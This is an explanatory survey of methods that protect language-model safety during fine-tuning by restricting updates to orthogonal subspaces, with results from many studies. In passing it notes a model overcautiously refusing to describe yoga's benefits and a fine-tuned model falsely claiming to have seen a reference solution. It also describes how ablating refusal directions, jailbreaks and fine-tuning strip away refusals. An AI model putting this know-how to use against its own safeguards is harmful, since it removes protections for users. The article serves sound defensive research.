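Constraining updates with activations can give a stronger guarantee than constraining them with gradients. A layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0, the layer's output for that input stays exactly the same, however large the update is. The directions orthogonal to all the stored inputs make up their null space, and an update that responds only to those directions doesn't change the layer's output for any stored input.

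Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, developed this approach for language models in order to correct individual facts without damaging others. They collected a layer's inputs for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and built a projector P onto its null space. Any update ΔW then leaves the stored facts alone:

$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0$$

For a single stored input x = (0.6, 0.8), P is the identity matrix minus xxᵀ. Then Px = 0, so ΔWPx = 0 for any ΔW.

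GuardSpace applies the same idea to safety (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*). It runs harmful prompts through the model, uses the activations to build a projector for each layer, and attaches the projector to a LoRA module. It also starts the module from the parts of the original weights that contribute least on harmful prompts. The module can change how the model responds to mathematics problems, for example, but it adds nothing to a layer's output on the harmful prompts used to build the projector.

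The guarantee extends beyond a single layer. If the first adapted layer gives the same output on a stored prompt, the next layer receives the same input, and so on. As long as every adapted layer has a projector and everything else is frozen, the model's prediction for the first token of its answer can't change. The guarantee doesn't cover the activations for later tokens of the answer, because the projectors come from prompts alone.

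In practice, the null space may also be empty. GuardSpace normally uses 520 prompts, which at ten tokens each would give 5,200 activation vectors, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer input in Llama-2-7B. These vectors will often have at least a small component in every direction. Fang and colleagues had the same problem and treated any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. With a cut-off like this, stored inputs can still have a small component in the "unused" directions, so the protection is only approximate.

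### Protecting what comes out

SaLoRA places its projection on the other side of the LoRA module. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, collect a layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts and their safe responses, and find the main directions U_C among them. A fixed matrix then filters everything the module produces:

$$h = Wx + (I - U_CU_C^{\top})BAx$$

Kim and colleagues group SaLoRA with GuardSpace, but the two methods affect a layer's output on a harmful prompt differently. Suppose the original output is (0.6, 0.8), which is also the protected direction, and an unfiltered module would add (0.5, 0). With a projector built from this prompt, GuardSpace would add nothing. SaLoRA would add (0.32, −0.24), making the output (0.92, 0.56). The component along (0.6, 0.8) is still 1, so the change would not affect a later layer that uses only this direction, but it would affect one that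 uses other directions.

SaLoRA has a weakness when several layers have modules. The filter controls what each module adds, but a module in an early layer still changes that layer's output, which changes the input x to the next layer. The next layer's Wx term can then move along a protected direction even though the module there adds nothing in that direction.

*Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* describes SAGE (safety-aware gated editing), which edits a model's activations while it runs instead of changing its weights. SAGE estimates a subspace of activations linked to refusal, then learns small edits that help with a new task and stay orthogonal to that subspace. Gates control when the edits take effect. At the point of each edit, the refusal component of the activations stays the same for any input, including requests that nobody collected. But later layers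 may combine the edited directions with the refusal signal in ways that the orthogonality constraint doesn't control.

### Using the directions of earlier training

O-LoRA uses earlier LoRA modules as a record of what the model has learned. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, reasoned that each module already contains the main directions in which a task changed the weights, so there is no need to store gradients. When the model learns task t, they freeze the old modules and add a penalty to the loss:

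$$\lambda\sum_{i<t}\|B_i^{\top}B_t\|^2$$

Each B is the part of a module that writes to the layer's output. The penalty is zero when the new module writes only in directions orthogonal to the ones the old modules use, but some overlap may remain after training if it helps with the new task. O-LoRA was designed to protect earlier tasks. It protects safety training only if the developer has stored that training as a separate module.

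*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does almost the opposite. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference, V, as the direction of alignment. It then projects a finished LoRA update onto V, but only in layers where the update is very different from its projection. In the toy example, if V pointed along (0.6, 0.8), Safe LoRA would keep the (0.18, 0.24) that the other methods remove and discard the (0.32, −0.24) that they keep.

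The reasoning is that alignment training has already moved the weights in this direction, so further movement along it should be safer than movement elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues present this as an assumption about how the weights are organised. But a projection keeps movement both ways along a line, so an update of −0.3s, which would push the weights straight back towards the unaligned model, would pass through unchanged.

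To save time, the researchers mainly use VVᵀ divided by the size of V instead of the exact projection formula. This is not a true projection, and it rescales the update as well as turning it, so some of the benefit may come from making the update smaller. *CSULoRA* (2026) also uses an alignment direction, but it gradually shrinks the other components of the update instead of deleting them.

### A penalty instead of a ban

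Elastic weight consolidation discourages movement in important directions without forbidding it. Suppose the new task would ideally move the unit's weights by 0.5a, and the loss rises with the squared distance from that target. Now add a spring of strength λ that resists movement along s. The best compromise is

$$d = (0.32,\,-0.24) + \frac{0.3}{1+\lambda}\,s$$

When λ = 0, there is no spring and the compromise is the original update. At λ = 9, the safety readout moves by 0.03 instead of 0.3, and the task readout gains 0.338. As λ grows toward infinity, the compromise approaches the projected update.

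This example assumes that the spring acts along s itself, but the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed gives each weight its own spring. With separate springs, the second weight in the toy example would stay at zero, and the only way to protect safety would be to hold back the first. Limiting the safety readout's movement to 0.03 would also limit the task readout's gain to 0.05. The full projection gets 0.32 by moving the second weight to cancel the first weight's effect on the safety readout.

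Nayak and colleagues criticise elastic weight consolidation because its soft constraints slow forgetting without preventing it. But a penalty has some advantages over a projection. It depends on the total distance from the old weights, so it can pull the model back towards them after it has drifted, whereas a projection only restricts the next step. A penalty also needn't take up more storage as tasks accumulate, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is another quadratic penalty.

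### Which guarantees are exact

| Method | What it holds in place | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient descent | Outputs on stored examples | Local: small steps near the weights where the gradients came from |
| Fisher directions | Output probabilities on safety examples | Local, with some leakage through the directions left out |
| OSFT | The strongest pieces of each weight matrix | Exact for those pieces, empirical for safety |
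| AlphaEdit and GuardSpace | Layer outputs on stored inputs | Exact with a true null space, approximate with a cut-off |
| SaLoRA | The module's output along protected directions | Exact for what each module adds, empirical for refusals |
| SAGE | The refusal component where the edit occurs | Exact at that point, empirical for the final answer |
| O-LoRA and elastic weight consolidation | Directions or weights used by earlier tasks | Soft: the new task can outweigh the penalty |
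| Safe LoRA | Movement along the alignment direction | Empirical |

The exact guarantees don't cover refusals to requests that the developer didn't collect. Zhang and colleagues expect GuardSpace to generalise if its prompts cover enough kinds of harmful request, and they tested this by varying the number of prompts used to build the projector. The training data consisted of mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of the model's responses to new malicious requests were unsafe, but this fell to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220 prompts. The same equation protected the stored prompts in both cases, so the improvement came from how well those prompts represented later requests.

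## What protected-subspace updates have achieved

The case for protected-subspace updates therefore depends on how updated models handle requests that were not stored. The most thorough test so far is of SafeAnchor, which Guo and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the routing account) published in April 2026. They fine-tuned each model in several rounds, each on a different subject.

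### SafeAnchor: several subjects in a row

The researchers used LoRA to train two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained each on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming, with three passes through 5,000 examples per subject.

SafeAnchor first finds its Fisher directions, using 500 examples that include both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. This gave about eight protected directions per layer on average. SafeAnchor then removes some or all of the protected part from each task gradient:

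$$\hat g = g - (1-\alpha)\,UU^{\top}g, \qquad \alpha = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.5\,\mathrm{tr}F)$$

Here tr F is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues, which is large when safety depends heavily on that layer. If the sum is 2 or more, α is zero and the projection is complete. If the sum is 1, half of the protected part gets through. The loss also includes a small penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.

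After each subject, the researchers tested the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate had dropped more than 5% below its original level, they gave the model 200 steps of corrective replay, which mixed safety examples with data from the current subject. They then re-estimated the safety directions and merged them with the old ones.

The safety score is the average of three results: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions, and freedom from social bias. For Llama, the averages over five runs were:

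| Training method | Safety score | Score on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor, complete projection only | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| SafeAnchor, adjustable projection only | 82.4 | 60.8 |
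| The same with the output penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| The same with monitoring and replay (full method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The full method kept 93.2% of Llama's original safety score and 93.1% of Mistral's. On the new subjects, it came within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA for Llama and 1.5 points for Mistral. Guo and colleagues describe SafeAnchor as 18 to 42 points better than the alternatives. The 42-point gap is with ordinary LoRA, which has no protection. The closest rival, SafeGrad, was 17.8 points behind. SafeGrad is also a projection method, and it removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient.

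Complete projection alone accounted for 36.0 points of the 41.6-point safety gap between SafeAnchor and ordinary LoRA, but the model lost about 18% of what it would otherwise have gained on the new subjects. The adjustable version reduced that loss to about 8%. It also raised the safety score by 2.8 points, which is odd because it lets more of the task gradient into the protected directions. The researchers explain why it should help with learning but not why it should help with safety.

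Monitoring added only 1.5 points on average, since it triggered replay in just 3 of 15 rounds. Re-estimating the protected directions after each subject mattered more, as the full method's safety score fell to 80.1 without it.

These averages could hide a serious loss. Llama's score fell by 6.2 points, but the score is an average of three results that the paper doesn't report separately, so truthfulness alone could have fallen by 18.6 points while the other two stayed the same. The paper also gives refusal rates under an attack that adds an optimised string of text to each harmful request. SafeAnchor's model refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA. The attack ran for 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so a longer attack would probably succeed more often against all three.

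SafeAnchor slowed the decline in safety but did not stop it. When the researchers added finance and science, bringing the total to five subjects, SafeAnchor's safety score after each subject was 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6. Ordinary LoRA ended at 24.9. SafeAnchor's loss of about 2 points per subject showed no sign of levelling off. At that rate, the model would lose half of its original score after about 23 subjects, though five measurements are too few to support or rule out that forecast.

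### Freezing rotated weights in newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and ordinary fine-tuning may do less damage to newer models. WSR-Tune, a method from Kim and colleagues, rewrites a model's weights along new axes and freezes the coordinates that matter most for safety. They tested it on six models from several families, fine-tuning each on one set of mathematics problems. They averaged the attack success rate over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which reword a request to get past a model's refusals.

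| Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

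WSR-Tune improved safety in every model, and task accuracy fell in only one. The large improvements were all in Llama 2. In the four newer models, ordinary fine-tuning did less damage to safety, so WSR-Tune had less to prevent and improved safety by at most 3.7 percentage points.

The average also does not show which attacks still worked. After WSR-Tune, Llama-2-7B refused every plain request, but 18% of the prompts that used persuasion succeeded. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen no difference between WSR-Tune and some much weaker methods.

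The benefit of rotating weights onto new axes depended on the starting model. In the Llama-2-7B chat model, freezing important weights in their original form cut attack success to 9.2%. Rotation lowered it by another 2.3 points but also reduced task accuracy by 1.4 points. A separate safety-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B was much more fragile, and ordinary fine-tuning brought its attack success to 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, while freezing 10% of the rotated weights reduced it to 14.7%. Rotation may therefore help most when a model's safety training is weak.

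### AURA and Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up

Two other results offer less support for protected subspaces than they seem to, because they test something different. Das and Roy (2026) report in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* that their method, AURA, recovers almost all of a 23.3-point loss in safety. In their set-up, a frozen model switches between LoRA modules trained for different tasks while keeping its cached activations from the conversation so far. The main sequence goes from mathematics to following instructions to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which they use as the measure of safety. AURA keeps the modules' directions apart with a penalty of the same form as O-LoRA's.

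With an empty context, the model scored 58.4% on TruthfulQA. Immediately after the other tasks, it scored 35.1% with ordinary modules and 58.1% with AURA, which separates the modules' directions. The experiment shows that leftover context from earlier tasks can interfere with a safety module and that this separation can prevent it. But the safety module came last in the sequence, so no later training could have weakened it. The main experiment therefore didn't test the reverse arrangement described in the conference abstract of *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, in which later updates stay out of a safety subspace.

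The interference wasn't specific to safety either. Sequences that ended in reading comprehension lost 23.0 points, and those that ended in common-sense questions lost 23.6. A five-stage sequence is more relevant to continual learning because the researchers tracked the first skill, mathematics, as they added four more modules. The mathematics score fell from 98% to 68% with ordinary modules and was 93% with AURA. The main results compare AURA only with ordinary LoRA, so they don't show whether it improves on O-LoRA.

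In *Beyond Retention*, Meng (2026) uses "safety" to mean keeping a structured skill intact, in this case programming. Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up, the method, briefly trains a temporary copy of the model on saved examples from old tasks and records the gradients. It then projects the main directions of those gradients out of the updates for the new task. Meng trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to classify opinions, summarise meetings, write Python and answer science questions, in turn.

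Final coding accuracy was 10.57% with the projection method, 10.50% with no protection and 8.37% with replay. Meng presents this as a structural safety guarantee, but the method's 0.07-point advantage over no protection is too small to be meaningful. The coding results suggest that replay can damage a coding skill, but they give little evidence that projection can preserve one. On the two older language tasks, replay did best by a wide margin, and the projection method did slightly worse than no protection.

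### Protecting ability during safety training

Safety training can make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated this loss as forgetting. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), reverses the usual procedure by protecting general ability while the model learns to be safe.

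They calculated one gradient from examples of helpfulness and another from examples of truthfulness, using no more than a few hundred examples for each. They then removed those two directions from every safety gradient and recalculated them every few steps. Qwen2.5-7B went through supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation:

| Measure | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | OGPSA |
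|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Answering factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

OGPSA removed most of the alignment tax on these two abilities without weakening refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, protecting ability reduced some of the safety gains. Instruction following fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary safety training and only to 57.7 with OGPSA, but the StrongReject score was 94.5 with OGPSA, compared with 99.9 with ordinary training. On another set of safety prompts, the scores were 45.8 and 59.4.

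The model still learned to refuse after OGPSA removed the general-ability directions, so safety and general ability are at least partly separable. But this is a weak test, because OGPSA removed only two directions from a space with billions of dimensions, which would leave room for almost any training. It is more surprising that protecting so few directions prevented so much of the damage.

How much protection helped depended on which directions were protected. In tests with preference training alone, ordinary training cut the factual score from 3.33 to 1.57. The score fell to 1.94 with only the helpfulness direction protected, and to 3.17 with only the truthfulness direction protected. Protecting one ability therefore did little to preserve another. The same may be true of different safety behaviours, so protecting directions estimated from refusals might not preserve honesty.

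The directions also went out of date quickly. When the researchers calculated them only once, the factual score was 1.50, no better than with no protection. Recalculating them makes training take longer. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without OGPSA and 2 hours 56 minutes with it, though mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

Sun and colleagues made more modest claims for OGPSA in a later version of their paper. In the February version, they say that it provides a theoretical guarantee for both safety and general ability. In the later one, they call the result "a local first-order statement about the chosen reference losses" and warn against reading it as a guarantee for every ability. They also advise judging the method by individual benchmarks, because its average gain combines very different tests.

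### Larger models and longer runs

No published trial appears to have measured safety under protected-subspace updates in a model with more than 14 billion weights, or over the hundreds of updates that a model might receive after release. The SafeAnchor and AURA trials each ended after five stages. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measured safety across a sequence of tasks and included O-LoRA as a baseline, but its largest model had 8 billion weights.

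The best evidence from larger models concerns general ability. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested Subspace Tuning on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Like OSFT, the method protects the strongest directions of each weight matrix, but it trains only in the weakest 1%. After ordinary fine-tuning on science problems, models with up to 14 billion weights lost 30 to 40 points on tests of earlier abilities, such as coding and following instructions. With Subspace Tuning, the loss was smaller in larger models, and only about 1 point in those with 8 billion weights or more. These models also did better on the new task. A shorter experiment showed the same trend up to 32 billion weights.

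This is encouraging because it suggests that larger models have more room for updates that preserve old abilities. As with OSFT, though, refusals may depend partly on the weaker directions. The study didn't test refusals, and its closest thing to a measure of honesty was how often a model claimed to have seen a reference solution that wasn't in the prompt. One kind of fine-tuning taught a 7-billion-weight model to make this false claim, and Subspace Tuning made the claim much less common.

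Chavan and colleagues also measured how much Adam can undo a projection. When they projected the gradient before passing it to Adam in a model with half a billion weights, 69% of the final weight change still ended up in protected directions. Projecting the finished update instead reduced this to zero. SafeAnchor projects gradients and trains with a variant of Adam, so some of its remaining safety loss could come from the optimizer moving weights in protected directions.

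Researchers have tested longer sequences of tasks, but measured only task accuracy. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) covers up to 15 text-classification tasks. Each new task leaves less room for learning, but *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) found that a 3-billion-weight model still had 23% to 33% of its directions free after eight common-sense tasks and training in tool use. Running out of room is therefore not an immediate problem, at least for tasks as similar as these.

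The sequences have a bigger gap in what they test. A model could do well on TruthfulQA and still lie about whether it had finished a job. The SafeAnchor, WSR-Tune and AURA experiments also scored written answers, so they can't show whether an updated agent would stay within its permissions or accept being stopped partway through a task.

Repeated updates also raise the question of what to protect. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a Mistral model learned to classify news, then judge sentiment, then extract data. One method preserved the chosen directions of the original weights to within rounding error, but the model still lost skills it had learned during the sequence. Its average final accuracy was only 3.9 points higher than with ordinary training. A developer who corrects a safety problem after release would face the same difficulty, because directions chosen before the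 correction might not protect it from the next update.

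## Whether safety has a subspace of its own

A protected subspace must contain most of the directions that safety depends on, or updates outside it will still damage safety. It must also contain few of the directions needed to learn new tasks, because the projection blocks learning in those directions too. There is good evidence that a few directions matter a great deal for refusal, but researchers disagree about whether those directions are used only for safety.

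### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, had a single direction in its activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. The models' other abilities changed little.

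*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found similar evidence in model weights. Refusals in two Llama 2 chat models depended on about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the directions in each weight matrix. Removing these left most of the models' general ability intact.

If safety takes up so little of a network, a developer might hope to protect it by freezing that part. Wei and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-weight model, training it on ordinary Alpaca instructions while they froze the weights most important for safety:

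| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only when there was very little training. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights. If so, knowing which weights produce a refusal doesn't tell a developer which other weights could override it after further training. Kim and colleagues later had more success by freezing combinations of weights, though they trained on mathematics problems.

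Refusal can depend on more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse jailbreaks and measured how its activations changed. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions at right angles to it responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and could strengthen or weaken the dominant one. A developer who protected only the dominant direction could therefore still change the model's refusals by disturbing the smaller ones. The model also needs some of these features for ordinary tasks, such as recognising fiction when it helps someone write a novel.

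Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They found cones, which are sets of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the b's are orthogonal arrows and at least one λ is above zero. Every direction r in the cone affects refusal to some degree. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. Protecting a five-dimensional cone would still be cheap if new tasks had no special tendency to use it. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random update would lose only about 0.1% of its learning.

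A second finding by Wollschläger and colleagues is more troubling for protected-subspace updates. When they removed one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between had mixed the two. They found several refusal directions that didn't affect one another, but only by adding this as a separate requirement. *OrthAlign* trains a model on several preferences at once, keeping the updates for each preference in orthogonal subspaces, which it describes as non-interfering. This is true of the weight directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviours are independent.

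The single-direction and many-direction results may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of requests for professional advice. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost orthogonal. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, though the style of the refusals differed. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, plus many specialised ones.

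Their results also suggest that the examples used to estimate a protected subspace should cover many kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction estimated from any one kind undid at most 14.1% of refusals across the whole test set, while removing one estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 81.1%. A developer who collected only refusals about crime could miss much of what the different kinds have in common.

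A model's ability to recognise harmful requests may need protecting separately from its ability to refuse them. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for recognising a harmful request and another for refusing it. This fits the routing account, in which fine-tuning leaves recognition intact but stops it from leading to a refusal.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

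None of this shows that the directions are used only for safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that directly on five models and concluded that safety is highly entangled with general learning. The models were Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion).

To find candidate safety directions, the researchers subtracted the weights of each base model, which had only been pretrained, from those of its aligned version. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each resulting matrix by how far alignment training had moved the weights along them. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they built a second set of candidates by training base models only on safe answers.

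They then fine-tuned the models on three kinds of data: useful (20,000 mathematics problems), harmful (4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers), and mixed (80% mathematics and 20% harmful). They projected each change in weights onto the top k candidate directions, which let them keep only the part inside the candidate subspace or only the part outside it.

Removing any part of an update weakens it, so the experiment needed controls. One used k directions chosen at random from the alignment update, and the other used k directions from a random matrix.

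The share of each update's squared length that fell inside the subspace rose steadily with k, and it was about the same for useful updates, harmful updates and the random controls. If the candidate directions were special to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful updates than for useful ones.

The top directions did have more effect on behaviour. The table gives results for updates confined to half of the available directions. Accuracy was measured on models trained on mathematics, and harm, scored from 1 to 5, was measured on models trained on harmful data. The random half comes from the first control.

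| Model | Accuracy, top half | Accuracy, random half | Harm, top half | Harm, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 23% | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55% | 53% | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 64% | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 74% | 1.66 | 1.53 |

The top half beat the random half for both kinds of learning in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive in these directions, so an update along them produces more of whatever behaviour the training data teaches.

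However, the top directions' advantage over random ones may have been larger for harmful learning than for mathematics. In Llama-2-7B, full training on mathematics raised accuracy from 20% to 30%, and full training on harmful data raised the harm score from 1.74 to 3.41. The top half of the directions kept 60% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 50% for the random half, and 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21%. By this measure, the advantage was larger for harmful learning in four of the five models. The differences in accuracy are only a point or two, so this is weak evidence, but the directions could still have some special connection with safety.

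In a more practical test on the mixed data, removing more of the candidate directions reduced both mathematical accuracy and harm. If the harmful learning were in those directions, removing them should have preserved what the model had learned about mathematics. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at a similar rate.

In the reverse operation, which keeps only part of the mixed update, the choice of directions mattered little for Llama-2-7B. Full training gave 30% accuracy and a harm score of 3.08. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 25% and 2.15, and keeping a random half gave 26% and 2.09. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception. Keeping its top half produced more harm than keeping a random half (1.60 against 1.46) and slightly lower accuracy, so harmful learning may have been somewhat concentrated there, but not enough to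 filter it out cleanly.

In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on general knowledge stayed steady and refusals of harmless requests stayed rare, so the projections had probably not just broken the models or made them refuse everything. The main results also held in a Llama model that the researchers had made safe by direct preference optimisation.

### Measuring how much two updates overlap

Perhaps safety has a subspace that the candidates missed. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be orthonormal bases for the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions in a space of d dimensions. Their measure is

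$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}, \qquad \text{expected by chance: } \frac{\max(k_1,k_2)}{d}$$

The top of the first fraction is the sum of the squared dot products between every arrow in one basis and every arrow in the other. The fraction is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. With one arrow in each basis, the fraction is the square of their cosine similarity, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.36. The chance level matters because large subspaces overlap even when they are chosen at random. Two random subspaces of 1,000 directions in a space of 4,096 have an expected overlap of 0.24.

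Alignment training makes a model safer, while harmful training does the opposite. The overlap measure ignores the sign of an update along a direction, so these two updates should overlap strongly if safety has its own subspace. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. But in the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the top pair in any layer. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with the useful one.

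Part of this result could come from how the researchers produced the updates. The useful and harmful runs started from the same aligned weights and used similar settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's own, very different training. Two short runs from one starting point may share directions whatever their data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the useful and harmful runs also shared a starting point in the safety-trained models, and there a different pair of updates overlapped most.

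Ponkshe and colleagues ran the same comparison on activations, using mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. Activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. The researchers take this as evidence against a safety subspace in activations too.

This last result does not rule out a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found, because two sets of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first varies equally widely for harmful and harmless prompts, while the second is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both sets span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

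### What the negative result leaves open

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a few directions can strongly affect refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger assumption that a stable subspace carries only safety, so that a developer could edit or protect it without affecting what the model has learned. They limit their claim to linear subspaces.

Their candidates came only from differences between sets of weights, which include everything that training changed. Other methods look for directions to which refusals are currently sensitive, and choose far fewer of them. Half of the directions in a matrix of width 4,096 is 2,048, and a subspace containing half of all possible directions can hardly be specific to anything. SafeAnchor protected about eight directions per layer and kept most of its models' safety scores.

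Safety appears more concentrated when measured with gradients. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated the gradient from a single harmful request paired with a refusal. In four models, the top 20 directions in each weight matrix held 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared length. Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because the gradient from one short example can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens. More informatively, the single example's directions had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with those from a whole set of safety examples, so different refusals seem to move the weights in similar directions.

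Training on that one example was also enough to repair a damaged model. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 30.9%. Ten passes through the refusal brought this to 0%, and the model's summarising score stayed at 71.3. For a model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the same treatment cut attack success from 95.5% to 0%. The unchanged summarising score suggests that the safety directions are at least partly separate from what the model had just learned. But the overlap figures compare safety gradients only with one another, so they don't show how much of an ordinary task's gradient would fall in the same 20 directions.

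Most developers fine-tune on harmless data, but Ponkshe and colleagues measured harm only after harmful and mixed training, not after training on mathematics alone. With mixed data, projection has to remove a harmful lesson and keep a useful one, which is very hard when both use the same directions. With harmless data, it only has to preserve refusals while the model learns everything else. It can do that even if the directions are shared, though the model learns more slowly. The results therefore show that projection is poor at filtering out bad data, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can preserve refusals during ordinary fine-tuning.

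Finally, safety might depend on different directions for different kinds of input, in which case no fixed linear subspace would capture it. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that linear methods for erasing harmful concepts often failed against unfamiliar jailbreaks. In their plots, a curved boundary separated the activations of jailbreaks from those of ordinary prompts.

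They also present a theorem that in nonlinear settings, removing all information about harmfulness distorts the activations more than replacing every activation with the average would. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose one number in the activations encodes harmfulness and another, independent number encodes the language of the request. Fixing the first number at its average removes the information about harmfulness and leaves the language untouched. The theorem could still fairly describe a model in which harmfulness affects every part of the representation, but whether real models are like that would have to be tested by experiment.

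### Few directions, but not separate ones

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "low-rank" and "separate" as the same property. Safety is low-rank if it depends on few directions, and it is separate if other abilities don't use those directions. In the toy network from earlier sections, safety is low-rank but not separate. It depends on a single direction, but protecting that direction reduces learning on the new task by 36%.

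In a real example from the study by Wei and colleagues, removing the single direction most important for safety, out of 4,096 in each matrix, cut the 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy on general tests from 58% to 38%. The study's best-known figures, the 3% and the 2.5%, don't show this overlap because they describe only what remained after the researchers had set aside everything that was also important for general ability. It isn't surprising that the most important directions matter for both safety and general ability, since a model has to understand a request to plan a fraud before it can refuse it.

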